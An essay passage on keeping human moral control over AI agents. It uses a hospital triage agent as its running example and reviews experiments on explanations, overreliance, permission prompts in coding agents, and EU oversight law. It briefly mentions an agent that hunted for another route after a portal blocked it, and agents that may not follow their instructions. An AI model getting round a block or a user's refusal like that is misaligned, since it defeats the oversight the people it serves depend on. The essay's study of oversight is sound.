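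A physician can also avoid ranking the two men by instructing the agent to draw lots when the guidelines don't settle a case. She has then made a decision that she can defend to either family, much like a person who knowingly tosses a coin. *Responsible Autonomy*, which lists random choice as one option for a machine that faces a dilemma, therefore goes too far in claiming that it makes both accountability and responsibility impossible.

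### Three ways to divide the work

Making a moral decision involves several jobs, which people and machines can share. In *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) distinguish noticing that a situation is morally sensitive, explaining what is at stake, making the decision and passing people's values to the machine. The hospital could divide these jobs in three main ways.

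| Arrangement | Who notices the moral choice | Who decides | What the machine has to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Physician, with the agent's help | Physician | What is at stake under each option and why it recommends one |
| The machine flags moral choices | Agent | Physician for flagged cases, agent for the rest | What has happened so far and why this case needs her |
| The machine decides on elicited values | Agent, under her supervision | Agent, unless she steps in | What her answers will lead to, and which of them settled each case |

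When the machine advises, the physician considers each patient and the agent makes a recommendation. Van der Waa and colleagues show what useful support would look like with a surgical robot. A complication arises, and the surgeon moves to fix it. The robot has a record that the patient cares a great deal about quality of life, which the repair would reduce. It reminds the surgeon of what the patient said and describes how each available option would affect him. Without the reminder, she might have acted on instinct and unknowingly overridden his wishes.

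To do this, the robot needs enough moral knowledge to tell which facts matter, but its selection of facts can also steer her decision. If it mentions quality of life but not the patient's young children, she may believe that she decided freely when the selection determined her choice. The 2020 paper warns that explanations could bias people in this way and create a responsibility gap. The hospital could reduce the danger by asking the physician for her own choice before showing her the recommendation, but she may not have time for this with sixteen patients waiting.

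When the machine flags moral choices, it first assigns beds to the routine patients by itself. At the last bed, it stops, calls the physician and reports how many beds and patients remain. It also reports that the guidelines favour one man for his age and the other for his fitness, and she decides who gets the bed. The main attraction of this arrangement is that she can do other work until the machine calls her.

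This works only if the agent recognises every moral choice. Suppose ten of its 200 assignments involve a serious moral conflict. If it detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in ten of the other assignments, she receives 9 + 19 = 28 calls, about two-thirds of them false alarms. She never hears about the tenth case, so the agent decides it by default. The hospital can make the agent less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more real conflicts. The handover may also take longer than the time available to decide, as it would have in Tempe.

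When the machine decides using elicited values, the physician states her priorities beforehand, and the machine applies them to everyone while she watches. Van der Waa and colleagues see an advantage in tracing each decision back to a controlled elicitation. But they called a fully autonomous version impossible with the technology of 2020, and they doubted whether anyone could elicit human values adequately. They also found it hard to determine how often to repeat the elicitation, since people's values change. One sensible time to repeat it would be whenever the physician overrules the machine.

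The most important explanation in this arrangement comes before the shift, when she can still change the priorities that sent the carpenter to the ward. During the shift, she would have to check assignments about as fast as the agent makes them. (The next section describes experiments that compare the three arrangements.)

### When nobody can keep up

Some machines make all three arrangements useless. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers systems that are too fast to supervise, such as defences against a cyberattack, or too numerous, such as swarms of drones. She also considers systems that are too slow to hold a supervisor's attention, such as an unmanned vessel that crosses an empty ocean for months.

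Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", which a commander signs before the machine sets out. It describes what the machine can do and in what conditions, which missions it may undertake, and what it must record. It also sets out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for each of the machine's functions. The commander prepares by working through simulations at a speed that suits a person. The simulation slows events down for a cyber defence, so that she can examine each decision, and speeds them up for the ocean vessel. She also has to plan for inaction, for example by deciding whether the vessel should give away its position on a secret mission to help a stranded boat.

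Devitt's proposal is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. These directives have had some uses, such as with dementia patients, but Devitt acknowledges "a wealth of evidence" that they often fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients can't foresee how their illness will develop, and their conversations with doctors rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt argues that a machine is easier to limit than a human illness, and that it can't abandon the directive or depart from the actions the directive authorises.

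The reply works for a torpedo but is doubtful for agents built on language models, which may not follow their instructions. The analogy is also weak because a patient's directive has authority only over her own body, whereas a commander's directive concerns other people. Careful preparation can make the commander responsible for what follows, but it doesn't give her the right to decide it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would limit where the machine works instead of trying to foresee everything it might do there. Engineers already define an "operational design domain" for automated vehicles, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions the vehicle can handle. The proposal adds a moral boundary. A hammer can drive nails or injure someone, but people ought to use it only for nails. Likewise, a machine should do only what it can do and ought to do.

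Designers would have to write down the domain, after consulting the people it affects, and then build in something that keeps the machine within it. For physical limits, they can borrow from aviation, where software blocks commands that would take an aircraft beyond its safe speed or angle. The Goalkeeper, a naval gun described by van Diggelen and colleagues, has such a domain. It fires on its own only against fast incoming missiles in open water, where falling debris does less harm and targets are easy to identify.

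Moral limits are harder to build in. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the boundary to remain unclear, because people disagree about it and many of the relevant considerations can't be measured. They want people, not the machine, to decide when it should depart from its domain. That requires someone to be available when the machine reaches the boundary, and often nobody is when systems are too fast or too numerous. Designers of such systems should set the boundary well before the point where moral doubt begins. A simple example is the rule that the triage agent must hold the last intensive-care bed for the physician to assign.

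### Agents that ask for permission

Millions of people now face a version of this problem at work. Software agents that write code, send messages or manage files often stop to ask the user to allow or refuse an action. Such permission prompts resemble the second arrangement, in which the machine flags a choice and the person decides. Research from 2026 suggests that these prompts often fail in practice.

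Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approved 97 per cent of its permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Most requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To test for carelessness, the company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

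An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several of its plans. These figures come from a vendor and support its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on code they cared about. But the drop over a session is what one would expect from Bainbridge's account of monitoring.

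The prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows everything in that script. A physician asked to approve "write record 4471 to ICU-3" would likewise be unable to tell from the prompt what they were allowing.

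One remedy is to ask the user to approve a whole plan or session instead of each command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that do this, and the trade-off between tiring the user and letting too much through. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. People apparently exercise more judgement when they see what the agent is trying to do, though many rejections may have been about the software's design rather than any risk. An agent may also do something that was not in its plan.

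Another remedy is to let users set rules in advance, a small-scale version of Devitt's directive. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

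The group with rules did worst. Its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points lower than the automated reviewer's. The 35 people in the group faced 245 such actions, and 148 of them, about 60 per cent, went through. The rules allowed only 15 of these automatically. The agent asked about the other 133, and people approved them. Most of the group's rules, 114 of 140, were set to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent wanted to act.

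An unrequested action isn't always unwelcome, so some of those approvals may have been reasonable. The study still casts doubt on the idea that being able to write the rules gives a person moral control. Choosing "ask" is sensible for someone who can't foresee the cases, and the physician might well choose it for the last bed. Being asked protects her only if she makes a real decision, which is more likely if the agent asks rarely and shows her what is at stake.

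Users seem to approve fewer individual steps as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. According to Blockchain News, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from about 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Experienced users may be supervising more intelligently, by watching for signs of trouble instead of answering every prompt. But users may also interrupt to add a detail they forgot to mention, and they cannot interrupt an agent that runs while they sleep.

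Anthropic designed the automated check to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Organisations can add prohibitions, and the check ignores users' own permissions if they are broad enough to let any program run. Anthropic's judgement therefore sometimes overrides the user's, which is easy to defend when the danger is a deleted database. But a check like this looks for damage and breaches of authority. An agent that gave the last bed to a married man would be doing its assigned job within the hospital's own system, so the check would probably let it proceed.

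*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about how they handle such requests. It recommends that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended, and that they not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since the user may just be tired. If the physician approves ten assignments in a row at four in the morning, the agent shouldn't conclude that she no longer wants to be asked.

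They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, not just a single action. When a user refuses one command, an agent that still has the same goal may look for another way to reach it, as the agent at the Medicare portal did when the portal blocked it. A user who objects to the attempt itself needs a button that rejects all of it, not only the command on the screen.

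## Do people keep more control when the machine explains itself?

An explanation can help the physician keep control only if she reads it, understands it and acts differently because of it. Three experiments on moral tasks bear on this, two set in the simulated emergency unit and one in a burning building. Their results are weaker than the arguments for explanation suggest, although one kind of explanation did change what people did.

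### Seven professionals under time pressure

In November 2020 van der Waa and colleagues gave the triage task to seven health professionals in the Netherlands. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each professional first triaged sixteen patients alone. Six then worked with three agents, one for each way of dividing the work: one advised, one shared out the patients, and one decided everything using values the professional had stated. The seventh did not work with the agent that shared out the patients because of technical problems. All three agents offered explanations. The professionals thought aloud during the task, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

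The professionals hardly used the explanations. With the advising agent, they felt too rushed to take in the text. With the agent that shared out patients, two of them left patients to the agent without reading its explanations, because reading took too long. One who watched the autonomous agent said, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." Yet in the interviews they all called the explanations useful. Asking hospital staff whether they want explanations will therefore reveal little about whether they will read them.

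The way these experienced professionals used the advice is more worrying. When the agent disagreed with them, many took this as a sign that they should change their decision. The advice came from ten people who were not experts, and who had answered an easier question by judging each patient as if beds were unlimited. But the professionals assumed that it represented what doctors in general would do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

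One sentence about where the advice came from might have prevented this, but the agent instead listed the patient characteristics that the ten people had mentioned most often. One professional said he could ignore the explanations because the agent represented other doctors. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and disregard information that contradicts them. They also point out that designers add explanations partly to correct excessive trust, but people who trust an agent too much see no need to read them.

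How much control the professionals felt depended on whether they could intervene immediately. They felt adequately in control when the agent only advised. When it shared the work, five found it hard to keep an overview, partly because the agent kept filling beds they might have needed. When it decided everything, they felt no control, even if they thought it was following their values. None saw answering the questionnaire beforehand as a way to exercise control. They did not feel responsible for the autonomous agent's decisions, although the researchers had told them they were.

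Interviews with seven people can't establish how common any of this is. The professionals also all used the agents in the same order, and most had been through 48 patients before they reached the autonomous agent, so some of their discomfort may have been fatigue. The paper is also inconsistent about how many preferred the advising agent, giving three in one passage, five in another and all seven in a third. The finding that the professionals neglected the explanations is better supported, because they did so with all three agents and gave much the same reason each time.

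### Three ways to measure control

Van den Bosch and colleagues repeated the task in February 2021 with 21 people who had no medical background. Again, everyone started alone, but this time each person worked with the three agents in random order. The researchers measured the three kinds of control separately.

| Kind of control | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Ratings of overview, time pressure and the distribution of care, plus contentment with four past decisions chosen at random | No significant difference between conditions |
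| Normative | Share of decisions that a medical expert considered compatible with the guidelines | 54 per cent overall, highest when person and agent divided the patients, next highest with advice |
| Moral | +1 for a decision that fits the person's stated values, −1 for one that conflicts with them, 0 for one unrelated to them | Averages from −0.22 to 0.12, indistinguishable from zero |

When the agent decided everything, compliance with the guidelines was not significantly better than when people worked alone.

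The results are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It says that people who received advice or shared the patients "were able to exercise more control", and that the three measures "can serve as a practical approach" to assessing it. But people did not rate their control significantly differently, and the moral score showed no differences. The researchers concede in their conclusion that the score was not sensitive enough. Besides guideline compliance, the design of the team affected how many simulated patients survived and how healthy the survivors were, but those results measure performance, not control. The other differences were in how likeable, believable and morally burdensome people found the task. The researchers treat these as signs of subjective control, but that inference is weak. A person may feel less burdened because someone else is making the decisions, whatever she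 thinks about who is in control.

The researchers had built each participant's stated values into the autonomous agent, yet its decisions got a moral score of −0.14 against those same values. Either the values had too little weight to affect who got a bed, or the score couldn't measure their effect. In both cases, a score near zero is not evidence that people lacked moral control. The standard deviation with the advising agent is also hard to reconcile with averages over sixteen decisions, because 0.98 is nearly the largest possible on a scale from −1 to +1.

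Van den Bosch and colleagues blame the way they asked about people's values. They had asked directly whether, for example, age should count when beds are scarce, and they now think such questions prompt too little reflection. They would prefer to present people with situations and let them show their values through their choices.

The guideline measure is also flawed because it doesn't account for how many beds were free. The expert, an ambulance nurse with more than twenty years' experience, judged 64 patients one at a time without knowing this number. If a participant sent a severely ill but fit man to the ward to save the last intensive-care bed for someone sicker, the measure would count this as a violation, even if it was the best decision in the circumstances.

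We also shouldn't conclude that people feel equally in control whoever decides. The test statistic for self-rated control was 6.17 with three degrees of freedom, so differences this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. That is too often to claim an effect, but with only 21 people, the result is weak evidence that there is none. The experiment also can't show whether explanations help, because it varied who made the decisions, not what the agent explained.

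### What explaining the consequences changed

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) report an experiment whose main variable was the machine's explanations. They recruited 72 people, most of them under 35 and with a university degree, to supervise firefighting agents in a simulation based on how the Rotterdam fire brigade works with its robot. Each participant had fifteen minutes to search fourteen offices with an agent and rescue everyone inside.

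When a difficult decision came up, the agent estimated its moral sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 6. It then assigned the decision either to itself or to the participant, who could overrule that assignment. The researchers derived the estimates from a survey of 54 people. For the decision whether to send in firefighters to rescue an injured victim, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × (minutes until the building may collapse) − 1.91 (if the temperature is below the safety threshold) − 0.48 (if the victim is close to the source of the fire)

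Suppose the building may collapse in 40 minutes, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is far from the source. The sensitivity is then 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47. Each participant worked with two agents, and the less autonomous one handed over every decision above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The more autonomous agent handed over only those above 5, so it would make this decision itself unless the participant stepped in. People in the survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding once the sensitivity reached about 4.2, so by that standard the participant ought to step in.

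Everyone saw the situation, the options, the predicted sensitivity and who would decide. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw how much each feature, such as the temperature, had contributed to the prediction. The third group instead saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option.

The researchers had registered eight predictions in advance, and four of them failed.

| Prediction | Result |
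|---|---|
| People trust the less autonomous agent's competence more | No difference found |
| Explaining consequences lowers trust in the more autonomous agent's competence | No difference found |
| People trust the less autonomous agent more on moral matters | Confirmed |
| Moral trust in the more autonomous agent is highest with no extra information and lowest with consequences | No difference found |
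| When both agents explain consequences, people agree less with the more autonomous one | Partly confirmed: they agreed less with it whatever it explained |
| People agree less with the more autonomous agent when it explains consequences | Partly confirmed: the effect did not clearly depend on the agent |
| People have more control over the less autonomous agent | Confirmed, with scores of 51 and 47 per cent |
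| People have more control when agents explain consequences | No difference found |

The researchers measured agreement as the share of an agent's assignments that a participant left alone, and ranked all the scores from lowest to highest. People who saw consequences took more decisions back, with an average rank of 59, compared with 78 for those who saw feature contributions and 80 for those who saw nothing extra. With the more autonomous agent, people who saw consequences took back more and more decisions once the sensitivity passed about 4.1, while the other two groups showed no such rise. Overall, though, the link between the explanation and people's interventions was weak, at 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1.

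People can take a decision back and still make it badly, and a list of things that could go wrong may simply alarm them. The rise at higher sensitivities suggests that participants were telling cases apart, but there is no sign that this helped the victims. Most participants rescued all of them, and the explanations made no significant difference to the number rescued.

The researchers wrote the on-screen consequences in advance by hand, but the agent made its assignments with the formula, so the consequences were also not the agent's reasons. The list of feature contributions was the faithful explanation, and people who saw it behaved much like those who saw nothing extra. Learning what was at stake in the fire did change people's behavior. This information is closer to situational awareness than to an account of the machine's reasoning.

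Faithful explanations may still be useful. The feature lists gave participants little to object to, because temperature and time to collapse are reasonable things for a firefighting agent to consider. If the list had included "victim is married", participants might have taken over many decisions.

### Why the control score did not move

Explaining consequences didn't raise people's control score, which is odd if it led them to take more decisions back. Part of the reason is how Verhagen and colleagues calculated the score. They measured the control people said they had exerted, their awareness of the situation, their understanding of the agent, the appropriateness of their interventions, and their sense of responsibility. They then put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and used the lowest as the score.

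Suppose a participant scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.8, so her control score is 0.3, the lowest of the five. If a better explanation raises the appropriateness of her interventions from 0.3 to 0.7, her control score rises only to 0.45, because her understanding of the agent is now the lowest. If her understanding had been the lowest to begin with, her control score would not have changed. There is a good argument for this rule, since a person who understands everything but never intervenes when she should isn't in control. But it makes the control score depend heavily on whichever measure is hardest to do well on.

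Understanding of the agent set the score most often, in 39 per cent of cases. The researchers tested this understanding partly by asking which victim the agent had found in which office. Someone can forget that and still know why the agent left a decision to them.

Inappropriate or missing interventions determined the score in 4 per cent of cases when people saw consequences, 10 per cent when they saw feature contributions and 16 per cent when they saw nothing extra. People's own reports of how much control they had exerted, which included questions about time pressure and discomfort, determined it in 24, 17 and 16 per cent respectively. Explaining consequences may therefore have improved people's interventions but made the job more of a strain.

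Participants took back only 27 per cent of the decisions that the more autonomous agent kept although they were at or above 4.2. This is a stronger lesson for the hospital, and it supports the rule that the agent must hold the last bed for the physician instead of relying on her to take the decision back.

### Feeling in control

One of the two firefighting agents gave people 71 per cent of the decisions and the other gave them 19 per cent, but only 38 of the 72 participants noticed a difference. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous agent. Verhagen and colleagues cite this as support for the view that people prefer more involvement, but those 22 people were fewer than a third of all participants.

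Feeling in control is therefore a poor guide to being in control, as the triage experiments also show. The professionals felt in control of the advising agent while they were changing their decisions to match the opinions of ten laypeople. The volunteers in the 2021 repeat reported a fairly good overview and little time pressure, but many told the experimenter that the task was difficult, and some worried whether they had done the right thing.

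A study at Delft University of Technology, *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, examined situations in which a person's control takes effect only later, as when the physician sets her priorities before a shift. Explanations improved people's awareness of the situation, including their ability to foresee what would happen, but had no significant effect on how much control they felt. People who often played computer games tended to feel more in control, which presumably had little to do with what the agent was doing. But people with better awareness of the situation also felt more in control, so the feeling had some basis in fact.

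The physician's sense of control still matters. Van der Waa and colleagues argue that people who don't feel responsible for an agent lack the motivation to exercise the control they have. A hospital should therefore ask her how much in control she feels, to find out whether she is likely to use her control. But it shouldn't take a high rating as proof that she has control, since she might also give a high rating if her stop button weren't connected to anything.

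### When explanations make people too agreeable

Most research on explanations uses tasks that have a correct answer, which makes overreliance easier to measure. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested people on three sets of such tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People did better with the AI's help, but explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

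Earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but according to Bansal and colleagues this happened only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. An invented example shows how such a result can arise. An agent makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and a person who can't tell good ones from bad accepts 70 per cent of them. She accepts 56 good recommendations and rejects 6 bad ones, so she is right 62 times. Explanations then lead her to accept 90 per cent. She accepts 72 good ones and rejects 2 bad ones, so she is right 74 times.

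Her accuracy has risen by twelve points, but her judgement hasn't improved. She now accepts 18 of the 20 bad recommendations instead of 14, and she would have been even more accurate if she had accepted every recommendation. The change may be worthwhile if only accuracy matters, but it reduces her moral control because her own reasons now make less difference to what happens.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference. Similarly, in a 308-person experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether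 correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the model supplied sources.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more hopeful account, in which reliance depends on effort. It argues that people tend to accept an AI's answer unchecked when checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, but that checking is worth the effort when the task is hard and the explanation makes mistakes easy to spot. The researchers tested this by asking people to find the exits of mazes with help from a simulated AI, and found conditions in which explanations reduced overreliance.

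This fits what happened in the emergency unit, where reading a paragraph took longer than deciding about the patient. It also suggests that the physician would catch a bad reason most easily if the agent stated it in a few words. She can reject "because he is married" in a moment. A short explanation lets her quickly check whether the reason is acceptable, but checking whether the agent really used that reason remains difficult.

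Overreliance means accepting a wrong decision, but the choice between the two men may have no wrong answer. A better test is whether the physician accepts a decision she would have rejected had she thought about it herself. To apply that test, the hospital has to know what she would have decided without the agent.

### Deciding first, and seeing both sides

One way to find out is to have the person decide before seeing the recommendation. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they make people think when they might otherwise just agree. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* acknowledges that these measures can reduce overreliance, but aims to show that explanations can sometimes reduce it without forcing functions.

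The best-known test is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 people made decisions about the ingredients of meals with a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the recommendation, and some saw it only if they asked. These measures reduced overreliance on the AI compared with simply showing an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so physicians who don't enjoy it might benefit least, even though they need these measures most.

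Deciding first also takes time. If it takes the physician half a minute per patient, she needs eight minutes for all sixteen, and patients still waiting can get worse. If the hospital requires it only for the last intensive-care bed, it takes her half a minute in total. The hospital could also record how often she switches to the agent's choice and ask her why. She is using the agent well if she switches because it flagged a heart condition, but she is repeating the professionals' mistake if she switches because "the system probably knows best."

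The other proposal is to leave out the recommendation. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller suggests that a machine should give people evidence for and against each option. For the last bed, the agent might report that the younger man has more years ahead of him but is in poor condition, and that the older man is fitter but has less time to gain. She would then have no recommendation to defer to. Miller argued for this design without testing it, and someone still has to choose which evidence the agent shows.

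There is some evidence that showing people both sides could work. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people check factual claims with a language model. People relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong, and seeing arguments for and against the claim reduced this. But people who saw both arguments did no better than people who used a search engine. The firefighting experiment similarly showed participants what could go well or badly under both options, and they responded by making more of the decisions themselves.

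Both remedies give the physician more to do, and neither will help much if she is already overwhelmed. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that agents should detect when a person is under pressure and change how and when they explain. The professionals in their study asked for something simpler, which was to replace the text with visuals, but a moral reason is hard to show visually.

### What experiments of this size can show

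A study of seven people can reveal an unforeseen problem, such as professionals mistaking laypeople's opinions for those of doctors, but not how common the problem is. Even if all seven people in a random sample ignored an explanation, the share of people who would ignore it in the wider population could plausibly be as low as 65 per cent. This sample wasn't random, because the participants came from the researchers' own networks.

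Another weakness is that the experiments were simulations, so nobody died and no participant had to face the older man's family. Real responsibility might make a physician read more carefully, or real exhaustion might make her read even less, and these experiments can't show which effect would be larger. Practice could matter too, since participants spent at most a couple of hours with agents that a physician might use for years.

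In the most useful experiment, researchers would give physicians a triage agent without telling them that it favours married patients. One group would see a faithful explanation of each decision and the other would see none, and the researchers would count how many physicians in each group noticed the preference and stopped it. If 30 per cent would catch it without explanations and 60 per cent with them, about 42 physicians in each group would give the researchers a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The total of 84 is only a few more than Verhagen and colleagues recruited, although physicians are much harder to recruit than students. A third group could see plausible but false explanations, to test whether these leave physicians worse off than no explanation.

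## What does the law require?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop the AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that triage emergency patients. EU data protection law also lets patients ask how a machine reached a decision about them. No treaty sets comparable rules for autonomous weapons, so control over them depends mainly on national policy and the general laws of war.

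The European rules serve two people with different needs. The physician needs to control the agent tonight, so an explanation that arrives a month later is no use to her. The older man, or whoever speaks for him, needs to find out why he did not get the bed and whether he can object, and a stop button doesn't help him do either.

| Rule | Who must act | Who benefits | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
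| AI Act, Article 13 | The company that supplies the agent | The hospital | Instructions, and output it can interpret |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The supplier, through the agent's design | The physician who oversees it | The ability to monitor, override and stop it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The hospital | The patient | An explanation of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision |
| General Data Protection Regulation, Article 15 | The hospital | The patient | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision |

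### What the physician must be able to do

Under Article 13, the supplier must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. If the supplier disclosed in them that the agent can send severely ill patients to the ward while intensive care has free beds, the physician could learn this before her first shift, but she couldn't learn from them what decided tonight's case.

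Article 14 comes closer to that. Its first paragraph, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The fourth paragraph, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
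- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or something similar.

The physician with only a stop button would fall well short of this list, because she could not reverse any assignment. With an override, she could give the last bed to the older man. But the list does not give her the power to change the ranking, so she might have to correct the same mistake every night. The list also applies only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", and a supplier could argue that interpreting the output only means knowing which patient goes where. It is open to dispute whether she must also learn that age outweighed fitness.

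Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. That purpose plainly covers an agent that favours married patients. It helps less with the choice between the two men, because either decision puts someone's health at risk and the physician mainly needs a reason she can defend.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biological traits. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This resembles the positive human action that the campaign group Article 36 demanded for weapons. The Act doesn't require such confirmation for triage, so an agent may fill beds unless someone stops it.

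Under Article 26, the hospital also has a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that names a physician as overseer but gives her no authority to overrule the agent would break the law. This requirement gives her some protection from becoming Elish's moral crumple zone, although the Act doesn't specify how many patients one overseer can reasonably watch.

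### When these duties begin

Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the postponement covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26.

The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these include systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. National Law Review gives medical devices as an example, so the later date may matter to a hospital whose triage agent is built into one. Systems already on the market before the relevant date can remain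 exempt for longer if nobody significantly changes their design.

The start date of the patient's right under Article 86 is harder to determine. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, and Article 86 is outside Chapter III, which lawmakers postponed. On that reading, the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in Chapter III. A hospital could therefore argue that the right does not yet apply to any system.

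### What the patient may ask

Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies when a hospital, bank or employer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list, but applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right.

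This right still applies when a person makes the final decision. The hospital would have to tell the carpenter that an agent recommended the ward and that the physician accepted the recommendation. But "the main elements of the decision" might mean only the symptoms and priorities in the hospital's file, and the agent may have based its recommendation on something else.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been in force since 2018. The law firm Arthur Cox summarises Article 22 as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, unless an exception applies. When such decisions are made, Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the regulation does not specify how much information is meaningful.

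The EU Court of Justice answered that question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, better known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case. According to the press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing as insufficient. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at that rating. The Court held that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision.

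She was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, according to the passage that datenschutz-notizen quotes from the judgment. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* points out that she did not have a right to the algorithm itself. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result.

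For the carpenter, that could be the sentence "With a child, he would have gone to intensive care." From this counterfactual he learns that he was denied a place in intensive care because he had no children, and he can take that to a lawyer. It was a poor guide for the physician because it didn't show her how to repair the rule, which the carpenter doesn't need to do. Since people use explanations for different purposes, it makes sense that the IEEE grades transparency separately for different audiences.

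The word "actually" matters most here. If the agent preferred married patients but the hospital tells the older man that age decided his case, the hospital has not described the principles actually applied, even if everyone there believes the explanation. The ruling therefore appears to require a faithful explanation, at least for automated decisions. A hospital that uses an opaque agent may have to test it by swapping details on patients' cards before it can lawfully explain a decision. The ruling did not prescribe such tests, and a court might accept less.

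Companies can't refuse to answer just by claiming a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that they must submit the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. That could easily happen in triage, since the older man lost the bed to someone whose age and fitness are confidential.

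The older man's right to ask about the agent's logic also depends on how much the physician did. He has that right if the agent assigned the bed alone. If she used its advice but made up her own mind, the decision was not solely automated, and the GDPR may not give him the right. That is defensible when she can tell him her own reasons. It would be perverse if she had only clicked "approve", because the hospital could then avoid explaining the agent's logic by adding a person who contributed nothing.

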